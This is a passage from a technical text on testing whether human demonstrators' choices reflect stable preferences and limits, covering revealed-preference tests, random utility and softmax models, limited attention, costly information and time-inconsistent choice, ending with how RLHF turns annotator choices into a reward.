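Ding and Xue observe that the volunteers tended to take the shortest permitted path. On their grid, this is weak evidence that people optimize. The model allowed only moves up and right, so every permitted route from the start to the goal has the same number of steps. A volunteer who picked among these routes at random would also have taken a shortest one.

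Doctors could use constraint inference to find out which movements a patient avoids. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) propose this for low-back pain without a known cause, where the constraint would be a limit on how far the patient can or will bend a joint. They have tested the method on simulated pendulums but not yet on patients. They also warn that a larger forbidden region can account for more of a demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour, which makes it look more likely than a smaller one. A patient who moves clumsily could therefore seem more limited than they are.

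The work on drivers and treatment plans discussed earlier has the same gap. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh first tested whether the people they studied had stable limits. The 2018 steering experiment used an assumed margin for human error, without measuring the errors.

For manipulation tasks, such as moving an object by hand, Stocking and colleagues describe methods that look for regularities. If the hand or tool keeps the same orientation throughout a demonstration, the program infers that it has to. But someone who always carries a cup upright may be trying not to spill, or may just hold cups that way out of habit. Giving them an empty cup would help show which.

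## Decide whether random error explains the violations

On Monday the commuter took the bridge, which needed 30 minutes, although the village road needed only 25 and she used it two days later. If she wants the shortest journey and her limits are fixed, these records contradict each other. But the log may show the wrong travel times, she may have missed her turn, or she may have felt like seeing the river that morning. Each explanation calls for different evidence:

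| Source of error | What happened on Monday | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The log is wrong about the times or the route | A second, independent record of the same trips |
| Execution | She meant to take the village road and missed the turn | A chance to undo the choice, or a separate task in which her intention is known |
| Varying preference | She wanted something else that day | The same menus offered many times, to see how often she picks each option |

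If the error comes from recording or execution, the demonstrator may still have the stable goal and limits that constraint inference assumes. If her preference itself varies, the best case is that the variation follows a stable pattern.

### Errors in the record

Small recording errors can make consistent people fail an exact test. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) simulated households that discounted the future at a constant rate, then added errors to their recorded purchases. An exact test wrongly rejected constant discounting in 79 percent of cases.

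Varian proposed a remedy in 1985, which is to find the smallest change that would make the record consistent and ask whether the errors could be that large. If the recorded values are $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the recording error has standard deviation $\sigma$, compute

$$S = \min_{z}\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - x_i)^2 ,$$

where $z$ ranges over all records that pass the consistency test. If the hypothesis is true, the true values are one of these records, so $S$ can't exceed the sum of the squared true errors divided by $\sigma^2$. When the errors are independent and normal, that sum has a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. A researcher who rejects only when $S$ is above the 95th percentile of this distribution will therefore wrongly reject a consistent person at most 5 percent of the time.

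For the commuter, the smallest change that makes Monday's choice optimal takes 2.5 minutes off the bridge and adds 2.5 to the village road. If the log is typically off by 1 minute, $S$ is $2.5^2 + 2.5^2 = 12.5$, well above the limit of 6.0 for two values, so recording error does not explain her choice. If the log is typically off by 2 minutes, $S$ is 3.1, which is below the limit, so recording error could explain it.

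The same method works when the goal is unknown. For the person who bought 2 apples and 4 loaves at prices (1, 2), then 4 apples and 2 loaves at prices (2, 1), the smallest repair takes 0.2 apples and 0.4 loaves off the first purchase and adds them to the second. A tiny further change in the same direction then satisfies GARP. The squared changes add up to 0.4, and this sum divided by the error variance must not exceed 9.5, the limit for four values. Recording error can therefore explain the contradiction only if its standard deviation is at least about 0.2 units. Errors that large may occur in a shopping diary but shouldn't occur on a till receipt.

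Varian's test requires knowing the size and shape of the errors. Some researchers avoid this by choosing their own cutoff for the size of the repair. Aguiar and Kashaev object that a large enough repair makes any data pass, and that such a cutoff does not control how often the test wrongly rejects a consistent person.

Their own test assumes only that the errors average out across people in some known way (economists call such averages moments), for example that households report their total spending correctly on average. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because unrestricted errors could explain any data. The test uses, for each person, all the errors that would make that person's choices consistent. The hypothesis is not rejected if one can assign probabilities to these errors so that the average over everyone is zero.

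Suppose everyone in a large group has the record from the apples-and-loaves example, and we know that each person spent exactly 10 each time. To be consistent, a person must actually have bought more than 3⅓ apples the first time or more than 3⅓ loaves the second. Half the group could have bought 4 apples the first time and no loaves the second, while the other half bought no apples the first time and 4 loaves the second. The average purchases would then match the records, so the test would not reject random error as the explanation, even though every record contains the same contradiction.

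Now suppose every record shows 1 apple the first time and 1 loaf the second. Because the average is 1 and nobody can buy a negative amount, at most 30 percent of the group could have bought more than 3⅓ apples. The same goes for the loaves. At least 40 percent of the group must then contradict themselves, and the test rejects if the sample is large enough.

Errors that average zero can still be implausibly large, like the errors of 2 apples and 2 loaves that let the first group pass the test. A researcher who knows how large the errors can be should add that limit to the test.

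Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to the experiment with three accounts, in which few people satisfied GARP exactly. The group still failed when they assumed that people's hands slipped by amounts that averaged zero, with a test statistic of 299 against a critical value of 180. The group passed when they assumed instead that people misperceived the prices by amounts that averaged zero, with a statistic of 18. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misperceived prices are most likely the main source of error in such tasks. But their result shows only that misperception could explain the violations. A taste that shifted from choice to choice could look the same, because someone who briefly cares less about one account buys less of it, just as if its price had seemed higher.

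Aguiar and Kashaev also tested constant discounting on Spanish households. An exact test rejected it for similar shares of people living alone (84 percent) and couples (90 percent). Their moment-based test, which assumed that reported total spending was right on average, did not reject constant discounting for people living alone but strongly rejected it for couples. This difference is plausible because two consistent people can make inconsistent choices when they decide together. But the sample had 2,004 couples and only 185 people living alone, so the test was more likely to detect a failure among the couples. The result also depends on the assumption about errors, since they strongly rejected constant discounting when they assumed instead that the errors in each recorded quantity averaged zero.

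### When the null hypothesis is random behaviour

These tests take consistency as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data refute it. Few or noisy records can rarely refute it, so poor data favour consistency. The shuffle test of Cherchye and colleagues instead takes random behaviour as the null hypothesis, so consistency needs evidence and poor data are inconclusive. As the number of choices grows, this test becomes certain to detect someone who approximately maximizes a utility.

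A person's choices can be neither exactly consistent nor random. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), 33 people each made 108 choices in a brain scanner, dividing tokens between two accounts with equal odds of paying out. None of them satisfied GARP, but their median CCEI was 0.96, compared with 0.48 for simulated random choosers.

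If a system will act on an inferred constraint, it is safer to start by assuming that the demonstrator behaves randomly, because the system then needs positive evidence before it relies on the demonstrations. Rejecting randomness is only a first step, because a driver whose minimum distance changed halfway through the recordings would still be far more consistent than chance.

### Preferences that vary from choice to choice

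In the random utility model, each choice maximizes a preference drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the menu. The distribution may describe a population of people who each have a stable preference, or one person whose preference changes between occasions.

This model allows individual contradictions, but it still restricts how often people choose each option. Suppose many commuters choose between the motorway ($M$) and the bridge ($B$), between the bridge and the village road ($V$), and between the village road and the motorway. A majority prefers the first option in each pair, so the majorities form a cycle. To find out whether a mixture of consistent people could produce it, list the six possible rankings of the routes and count how many of the three majority choices each one agrees with:

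| Ranking, best first | $M$ over $B$ | $B$ over $V$ | $V$ over $M$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M, B, V$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $B, V, M$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $V, M, B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $M, V, B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $V, B, M$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B, M, V$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No ranking agrees with all three majorities, because it would have to be circular. Each ranking agrees with at most two, so the three shares add up to at most 2 in any mixture of rankings. If each majority is 2/3, the shares add up to exactly 2, and an equal mixture of the first three rankings produces them. If each majority is 3/4, the shares add up to 2.25, so no mixture fits.

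Observed shares also contain sampling error. With 100 independent choices per pair and majorities of 75 percent, the sum of the three shares exceeds 2 by 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence against random utility. With 20 choices per pair, the excess is only 1.5 standard errors.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, turn this reasoning into a general test. For purchases, they first cut each budget into patches where it crosses the others, because all choices on the same patch reveal the same preferences. A type is then a list that names one patch for each budget, and it is consistent if its choices contain no cycle. Each consistent type becomes a column of zeros and ones in a matrix $A$, like the rows of the table above. The observed shares $\hat\pi$ fit random utility if $\hat\pi = A\nu$ for some list of weights $\nu$, none of them negative.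 The test statistic measures how far the shares are from the nearest mixture:

$$J = N \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; (\hat\pi - A\nu)'\,\Omega\,(\hat\pi - A\nu),$$

where $N$ is the total number of observations and $\Omega$ sets how much each share counts. The critical value comes from a bootstrap:

1. Find the mixture closest to the observed shares, giving every type at least a small weight.
2. Resample the data many times, and shift the resampled shares so that they centre on this mixture. This imitates sampling in a world where the hypothesis is true.
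3. Measure how far each shifted sample is from the nearest mixture with the same minimum weights.
4. Reject random utility at the 5 percent level if $J$ is larger than 95 percent of these distances.

The minimum weight matters when the true shares are close to the limit of what mixtures can produce, as majorities of 2/3 are in the cycle. Sampling error then often pushes the observed shares past that limit, and the bootstrap has to allow for this. With 100 observations per menu and six rankings, one formula that Kitamura and Stoye suggest gives every ranking a weight of at least 0.036.

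The list of types can be very long. For seven budgets in British household spending data, one matrix had 336,467 columns, one for each type. The observed shares didn't fit any mixture of types exactly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, Youmbi (2024) reports evidence against random utility from the same survey. The data support Youmbi's alternative model, in which each type must satisfy only the weak axiom. That model allows a circular type, so it could explain any majorities in the three-route example, even 100 percent for each.

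A test on group shares can also miss inconsistent individuals. In the apples-and-loaves example, a person is inconsistent only if they buy fewer than 3⅓ apples on the first budget and fewer than 3⅓ loaves on the second. Random utility requires only that the shares of people who make each of these choices add up to no more than 100 percent. If both shares are 45 percent, the group passes, even though the same 45 percent may have made both choices and contradicted themselves. The test can miss this because it doesn't link each person's choices across budgets, which is also why it can use different people for each budget. If the same demonstrators face every budget, it is better to test each of them separately.

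Larger menus add further restrictions. For example, adding the village road to a choice between the motorway and the bridge can't raise the share of people who take the motorway. If researchers observe how often people choose every option from every menu, the choices fit a random utility model exactly when they satisfy the Block-Marschak inequalities. However, traffic counters may cover the motorway and the bridge but none of the side roads. Researchers often lump such unobserved options together as "other". Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, prove that this can hide violations and derive the extra inequalities to check.

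### Softmax choice is a stricter hypothesis

Softmax choice, the usual model of error in constraint inference, is a special case of random utility. It adds an independent random term of one particular shape to the reward of each option. For two options, statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, and the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are

$$\frac{P(a \text{ over } b)}{P(b \text{ over } a)} = e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))} .$$

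The rewards cancel along a chain, so the odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$. If people choose $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ 70 percent of the time each, both odds are 7/3. The odds of $a$ over $c$ must then be $(7/3)^2 = 49/9$, a share of about 84 percent. General random utility would allow any share from 40 to 100 percent. If people instead choose $a$ over $c$ 70 percent of the time, with 100 independent choices for each pair, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors.

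Pooling people can break this rule even if each of them obeys it. Suppose half the people choose $a$ over $b$ 90 percent of the time and $b$ over $c$ equally often, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled shares for these two pairs are again 70 percent. The first half choose $a$ over $c$ about 99 percent of the time and the second half 50 percent, so the pooled share is 74 percent instead of the 84 percent the rule requires. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such differences between people, along with cyclic preferences, as known violations of the Bradley-Terry model.

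Constraint inference usually applies softmax to whole routes, which makes allowed routes with equal rewards equally likely. This can easily be checked when the reward is known. Suppose two routes take the same time, and in 40 independent drives the commuter takes one 30 times and the other 10 times. Both must be allowed, since she used both. If she were equally likely to take either, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 times in 1,000. Changing $\beta$ can't explain the split, because $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward, which is zero here.

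If she takes the same route every time, the method will give strong evidence for a constraint, as in the earlier two-route example, even though she may only have a habit. Before using softmax to interpret the routes a person avoids, one should measure such habits where no constraint could be at work, as with the volunteers who crossed an empty floor.

The prediction also depends on how the researcher divides the routes. If the motorway and the bridge are equally good, softmax predicts that half of all trips use the motorway. If the map lists two motorway lanes as separate routes, softmax predicts two thirds. The commuter's behaviour is the same under both maps, so at least one prediction must be wrong. A grid of small squares has the same problem, because it creates many near-copies of some routes and few of others.

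### Slips of the hand

Error rates in easy choices help distinguish slips from noisy preferences. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) contrasts lapses, which are unintended responses, with noise in the estimates that people compare before choosing. Noisy estimates cause more errors when the options are close, whereas lapses occur at the same rate however different the options are. If lapses make the commuter miss her turn on 4 percent of mornings, they will do so even when the village road saves 20 minutes. A test should therefore include some choices in which one option is obviously better, to measure the lapse rate.

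In some tasks, slips explain all the inconsistencies. In the experiments in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, people judged which way a visual pattern was tilted and then estimated its orientation. The two answers disagreed in about 4 percent of trials. The researchers measured each person's lapse rate and hand precision, which accurately predicted how often the answers disagreed.

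Slips seem to explain much less when people choose along a budget line. After their main experiment, Kurtz-David and colleagues asked participants to move the pointer to a marked spot on the line, so any distance from the spot was an error of execution. Participants who pointed less precisely were not significantly more inconsistent in their choices between gambles (correlation 0.14). The correlation was similar (0.11) when the target position was given in numbers. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because with only 23 people in the pointing data, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. But they agree with Aguiar and Kashaev, who used a different method and ruled out hand slips as the sole cause.

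Kurtz-David and colleagues propose that the brain's valuation of the options is itself noisy. In their scans, activity in regions associated with value was higher on trials with more severe inconsistencies. Their model predicts this, because a worse option is chosen only when noise inflates its value. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show what made the valuations vary.

Driving takes more physical skill than moving a pointer, so slips probably matter more in driving. Some of them are visible in the path. *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* (2024) shows that people often start moving towards one answer and then correct themselves. Averaging many paths turns these corrections into a gentle curve that nobody may have followed, so one should examine each drive separately. If a car starts to leave the motorway and swerves back, the driver probably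 made a mistake or had second thoughts, so the few metres on the exit ramp are poor evidence of what the driver considers allowed.

People can also plan for their slips. A driver who expects to wobble will leave more room, and a method that ignores this may wrongly infer a rule requiring that room. We also can't assume that the driver chose the right margin for their measured steering error. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* measured how accurately people could touch a target under time pressure, and found that their beliefs about their own accuracy were systematically wrong.

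### When people repeat the same choice

When people face the same choice twice, a different menu or different stakes can't explain a change in their answer. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, asked people to choose repeatedly from the same sets of risky options. People often chose differently the next time, whether the repetition came after other questions or immediately. This replicates a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva. A slow drift in taste is unlikely to explain a switch between two consecutive identical questions.

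Adamo and Coricelli use the mouse paths to link the switches to deliberate randomization. If they are right, some of the variation that softmax treats as error is intended. A commuter may alternate between two routes because she likes variety, so her goal concerns the whole week rather than any single drive. Correcting her switches as if they were mistakes would put her on the same route every day, which she does not want.

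An experimenter can check for slips by letting the driver change each choice right after making it. The driver will usually correct a slip but has no reason to undo a deliberate switch. To check for deliberate mixing, the experimenter can add a third option, a coin flip between the two routes. If the driver would pay a small amount for the coin flip, she prefers it to either route, and no reward that scores each drive separately can represent that preference.

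## Test models of limited attention, costly information and changing preferences

If the commuter contradicts herself in the same way every time the same routes are open, random error is a poor explanation, because slips are irregular. Perhaps she overlooks some routes, doesn't think it worth checking the traffic, or changes her mind on the way. Economists have turned each of these ideas into a model with its own test.

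These models replace a fixed limit or goal with one that can vary. A limit or goal that varies freely would fit any record of choices, so each model needs a rule for how it may vary. For example, *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) allows a different preference for every menu but requires that a strict preference between two options remain when other options are removed. An option that someone would choose from each of two menus must then be among her choices when the menus are combined.

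### Options that go unnoticed

In the model by Masatlioglu and colleagues, a person has a fixed ranking but notices only part of each menu $S$. Call the part she notices $\Gamma(S)$. She picks the best option in it, and $\Gamma$ has to be an attention filter, which means that

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

Under this condition, removing an option that a person had not noticed does not change what she notices. The condition holds for a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, or a buyer who considers only the three cheapest suppliers. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one unnoticed product may make another easier to see.

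Recall the commuter who takes the motorway rather than the bridge, the bridge rather than the village road, and the village road rather than the motorway. Suppose that she takes the motorway when all three are open. If the bridge closes, she switches to the village road, and we can reason as follows:

1. If she had not noticed the bridge, closing it would have left her attention unchanged, and so her choice too.
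2. Her choice changed, so she had noticed the bridge.
3. She took the motorway although she had noticed the bridge, so she prefers the motorway.

We still don't know how she ranks the village road. She may like it best but notice it only when the bridge is closed, or she may like it least but overlook the motorway when the bridge is closed.

To test the model, write $x\,P\,y$ if she chooses $x$ from some menu and removing another option $y$ from that menu changes her choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a complete record, with one choice from every possible menu, fits the model if and only if $P$ has no cycles. They also state this condition as an axiom. Every set $S$ of options must contain a best option $x^*$ such that, for any menu $T$ that includes $x^*$, if the choice from $T$ lies in $S$ and removing $x^*$ would change that choice, then the choice from $T$ is $x^*$.

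Choices among only three options can never violate the axiom. Removing the rejected option from a pair doesn't change the choice, so every inference comes from the full menu and ranks the option chosen there above another. A fourth option, such as a ferry, makes a contradiction possible. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway when the bridge and village road are also open, but takes the village road if the bridge closes. This implies that she prefers the motorway to the bridge. Suppose she also takes the bridge when the motorway and ferry are open, but takes the ferry if the motorway closes. This implies that she prefers the bridge to the motorway.

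Limited attention can also hide a preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a shop, where product $x$ never appears while $y$ is in stock. She never buys $x$ when $y$ is available, so a program that learned from her purchases might conclude that something forbids her from buying $x$ then. When all four products ($x$, $y$, $z$ and $t$) are in stock, she buys $z$. When $y$ sells out she buys $x$, and when $z$ sells out too she buys $t$. These changes imply that she prefers $z$ to $y$ and $x$ to $z$, and therefore $x$ to $y$.

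If her choices never reverse, the model implies nothing about her preferences. *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2015) suggests assuming that she prefers what she chose unless a reversal contradicts this. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2022) instead assumes that people notice at least a minimum number of options, which makes the model stricter.

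### Shortlists and excuses

In Manzini and Mariotti's 2007 shortlist model, a person first drops every option that some other option beats on one criterion, then chooses among the rest by a second criterion. A car buyer might drop foreign cars if there are American ones, then take the American car she likes best.

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, model people who need an excuse for what they do. A person has several rationales, and an option is permissible if at least one of them ranks it top of the menu. She takes the permissible option she likes best. If $\psi(B)$ is the set of permissible options in menu $B$, this implies

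$$\psi(B^*) \cap B \;\subseteq\; \psi(B) \quad \text{whenever } B \subseteq B^* .$$

An excuse for choosing an option from a large menu therefore also works in any smaller menu that contains the option. The commuter took the motorway when all three routes were open, so she had an excuse for it, and that excuse still works when the only other open route is the village road. She took the village road in that case, so she must prefer it to the motorway.

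The same choices can imply opposite preferences under limited attention and rationalization. Cherepanov and colleagues retell an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia, found two and bought neither. Had there been only one, he would have bought it. Under rationalization, buying nothing was permissible with two on offer, so it would also have been permissible with one. He would still have bought the encyclopedia, so he prefers buying either one to buying nothing. Under limited attention, removing either encyclopedia changes his choice from buying nothing to buying the other, so he prefers buying nothing to buying either one, and he overlooks the option of buying nothing when only one is on sale.

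Telling these accounts apart requires evidence other than the choices themselves. Schelling presumably knew that he could leave without buying anything, and if so the limited-attention account is wrong. For a driver, the evidence could be a navigation log of the routes shown on her screen, although she may not have noticed all of them.

The three models forbid different patterns:

| Choices | Limited attention | Shortlist | Rationalization |
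|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes form a circle in pairs | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The motorway beats the bridge and the village road in pairs, but she takes the village road when all three are open | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| She takes the motorway over the bridge, the bridge once the village road opens, and the motorway again once the ferry opens too | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| She takes the motorway with the bridge and village road open, but the village road if the bridge closes; she takes the bridge with the motorway and ferry open, but the ferry if the motorway closes | Fails | Fails | Fits |

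A shortlist cannot explain the choices in the second row because an option that wins every pair must also win in the full menu. No other option eliminates it in the first stage, and it beats every survivor in the second. Any choices that fit a shortlist also fit rationalization, if the preference in the rationalization model is allowed to be circular. Masatlioglu and colleagues construct a shortlist over five options that no attention filter can reproduce, so limited attention is not simply a looser version of the shortlist.

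### Information that costs effort

Suppose the motorway is jammed on half of all mornings and clear on the rest, and the bridge is faster only when the motorway is jammed. The commuter can check the traffic as carefully as she likes before leaving. A researcher later learns whether the motorway was jammed and which road she took, but not what she looked at.

Caplin and Dean (2015) found two conditions that such a record must satisfy if she chooses her level of attention optimally. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ (clear or jammed), and let $p_m(a|s)$ be how often she takes action $a$ in that state in environment $m$. The environments differ only in their rewards $r_m(s,a)$.

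The first condition is called "no improving action switches". For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_s p_m(s|a)\, r_m(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_s p_m(s|a)\, r_m(s,b),$$

where $p_m(s|a)$ is how often the state was $s$ when she took $a$. On the days when she took one road, always taking the other must not have been better on average. If she picks the faster road only 40 percent of the time in each state, she fails, because doing the opposite would have been right 60 percent of the time.

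"No improving attention cycles" compares environments. Let $G_m(l)$ be the best average reward she could earn in environment $m$ with the attention she pays in environment $l$:

$$G_m(l) = \sum_a \max_b \sum_s \mu(s)\, p_l(a|s)\, r_m(s,b).$$

For any cycle of environments $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k$, with $m_{k+1}=m_1$, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^k G_{m_i}(m_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^k G_{m_i}(m_{i+1}).$$

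Suppose the faster road saves her 5 minutes on ordinary mornings and 20 minutes before a holiday. She picks it 80 percent of the time on ordinary mornings but only 60 percent of the time before a holiday, whatever the state of the motorway. Her average savings are:

| | Ordinary morning | Before a holiday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 16 minutes |
| With the two levels of attention swapped | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 19 minutes |

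If checking the traffic is equally hard on both kinds of morning, swapping would have taken the same total effort and saved her 3 more minutes. So no cost of attention, however high, explains her behaviour.

If she is right 60 percent of the time on ordinary mornings and 80 percent before a holiday, she passes, and we can estimate how much extra travel time she would accept to avoid taking the extra care. It must be at least 1 minute (0.2 × 5), or she would take the same care on ordinary mornings, and at most 4 minutes (0.2 × 20), or she would not take it before a holiday. On ordinary mornings when the motorway is clear, she still takes the bridge 40 percent of the time. If we ignored attention, we might attribute this to a dislike of the motorway or a limit on using it.

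*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2020) applies the two conditions to people or machines that gather information step by step and then decide. An example would be a doctor who orders tests until ready to choose a treatment. The researcher needs to know the patient's true condition and the chosen treatment, but not the test results or when the doctor stopped testing. The proof treats the whole series of results as one large observation.

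Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak first check whether any costs satisfy the conditions, a step that most constraint inference skips. They estimate costs only if some do, and the estimate is the full set of costs that fit, like the range from 1 to 4 minutes. Passing the check establishes only what they call relative optimality, meaning that each decision-maker does at least as well with their own strategy as with any other in the data. The commuter may pass even if she never tried a better way to check the traffic.

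The test also needs variation in the stakes because, as Krishnamurthy notes, some cost of information always makes the observed attention optimal in a single environment. If the rewards are also unknown, a constant reward with free information fits the behavior in any number of environments. He therefore requires the inequalities to hold by a positive margin, which excludes that trivial solution.

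### Preferences that change on the way

People sometimes make a plan and then abandon it, but a recording shows only what they did. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) study what such recordings can rule out. In their models, a person has one fixed preference at the first step and another at the second. A naive person takes the first step of her favourite plan without realizing that she may later want something else. A sophisticated person foresees what she will want and chooses her first step accordingly.

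Suppose that Carla and Dan each drive home by the motorway or the bridge. On either route they can then go straight home, stop at a gym or stop at a burger stand. One of the two burger stands is closed each day:

| | Monday: stand open only on the bridge route | Tuesday: stand open only on the motorway route |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | Motorway, then home | Bridge, then home |
| Dan | Bridge, then home | Motorway, then the gym |

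A single strict preference cannot explain either person's choices, because each could have made the same trip on both days. Carla's choices make sense if she is sophisticated. She knows she would stop for a burger if she passed an open stand, and she would rather not, so she takes the other route. She cannot be naive, because whatever she planned to do after taking the motorway on Monday was also possible on Tuesday, and vice versa. Her two choices of route therefore imply opposite preferences between the two plans.

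Dan could be naive, setting out each day planning to have a burger and losing interest on the way. If he were sophisticated, he would know on Tuesday that he would end up at home if he took the bridge, since he did so on Monday when that route offered even more options. He took the motorway to the gym instead, so he would have to prefer that to going home by the bridge. But the same reasoning about the motorway on Monday implies the opposite preference.

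Both drivers would mislead a program that looks for forbidden routes. Carla avoids a different route each day because of a limit she sets on herself, and Dan chooses his route based on a plan that he never carries out.

The general test for naive choosers compares two sets of plans across any group of occasions. The first set contains every plan the person could still carry out after the first steps she took, and the second contains every plan she gave up by taking those steps. If the second set contains all of the first, she cannot be naive, because she would have given up her favourite plan in the first set on one of the occasions for a plan she liked less. A naive chooser's later choices after the same first step must also not form a cycle.

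For sophisticated choosers, Echenique and Tserenjigmid use only the comparisons in which earlier behaviour predicts what the later self would do, as in Dan's case. They prove that checking these comparisons for circles is a complete test if the first step differs on every occasion. With two routes home, this condition limits the record to two days.

A popular shortcut is much weaker. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) test household spending against quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values consumption $x_1, x_2, x_3$ in three periods at

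$$u(x_1) + \beta\left[\delta u(x_2) + \delta^2 u(x_3)\right], \qquad \beta < 1 .$$

The factor $\beta$ gives the present extra weight. The test checks equations that must hold at the household's best choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that some spending patterns pass the test even though no sophisticated person with these preferences would choose them.

Suppose prices in the three periods are 8, 2 and 1, and a household consumes 3, 2 and 4 units. Under ordinary discounting ($\beta = 1$), the best choice requires $u'(3)/u'(2) = 4\delta$ and $u'(4)/u'(2) = 1/(2\delta)$. If each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, neither ratio can exceed 1. Then $\delta$ would have to be both at most 1/4 and at least 1/2, so the household fails this test. It passes the quasi-hyperbolic test, but any amounts would pass when prices fall over time and the first fall is proportionally larger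 than the second, as happens here. Passing is therefore no evidence that the household gives extra weight to the present.

### What the flexibility costs

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, compared models of limited attention and shortlists using choices by members of a website for knitters. In one experiment, 277 people chose from every menu that can be made from four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, but never from a menu of exactly three. A fixed strict ranking perfectly explained the choices of 195 people in the first experiment and 169 in the second. For the remaining 82 and 167 people, the table compares how often each model fits perfectly with how often it fits random choices from the same menus.

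| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 5% | 1.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

In the overwhelming-choice model, a person who notices an option in a large menu also notices it in any smaller menu that contains it. Rationalization has formally the same rule, so the figures apply to both if the person's preference is a consistent ranking.

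Limited attention fits everyone in the poncho experiment, but the test could not have rejected it. The attention filter restricts how choices change when one option is removed, and without menus of three, the only informative removals are from the full menu of five. As in the three-option case, these removals can only rank a single option above others, so the rankings cannot form a circle. Including the ten menus of three would have made a contradiction possible.

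A test can also miss a contradiction in the data when some menus are unobserved. De Clippel and Rozen warned in 2021 that earlier tests on limited data could wrongly find the data consistent with a model, because the unobserved choices must fit the model too. Suppose closing the motorway makes a commuter switch from the bridge to the ring road in one menu, and from the village road to the ring road in another. Under limited attention, she prefers both the bridge and the village road to the motorway. When the motorway, bridge, village road and ferry are open, she takes the motorway, but she takes the ferry if the bridge and village road both close. She must therefore have noticed the bridge or the village road and preferred the motorway to it, which contradicts her earlier choices. A test that compares only menus that differ by one option would miss this.

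The 91 percent for dresses is weaker evidence than it looks, because limited attention fits anyone who has a fixed ranking and departs from it only once. Suppose that in one menu a person takes $b$ although she likes $a$ best. Comparing that menu with others can imply that $b$ is better than other options in it, or that $a$ is better than an option outside it. No comparison implies that any option is better than $b$, so the implied preferences can't form a circle. Of the 82 people, 56 would have fit a fixed ranking if one of their choices had been different, so they would have passed whether they had overlooked a dress or clicked on the wrong one. Limited attention fits 19 of the other 26. That is still about twice the rate for random choices, but random choosers are usually further from any fixed ranking.

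A model can also fit a person's choices perfectly while barely narrowing down her preferences. When someone's dress choices fitted limited attention, an average of 1,932 combinations of ranking and attention filter could explain them. If we keep only the combinations that assume as much attention as the choices allow for a given ranking, about eight remain. If we instead assume a fixed ranking and allow a few mistakes, an average of 1.5 rankings, and usually just one, require the fewest mistakes. Showing the person the same menus again would help to decide between the two explanations, because she should rarely repeat a mistake but should again overlook a dress that she missed because of the menu.

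## Check the human judgements used to train language models

People who rate a language model's answers usually choose between two, and they rarely see the same pair twice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn these choices into a reward and train the model to earn it. Like constraint inference, RLHF assumes that the people who supply the data have stable preferences.

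### From ratings to a reward

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives every answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores to make

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

as small as possible on average, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry model, or softmax choice between two options. If annotators choose answer A over B 75 percent of the time, the best fit puts A's score $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ above B's. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model, but Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows that it rests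 on the same formula.

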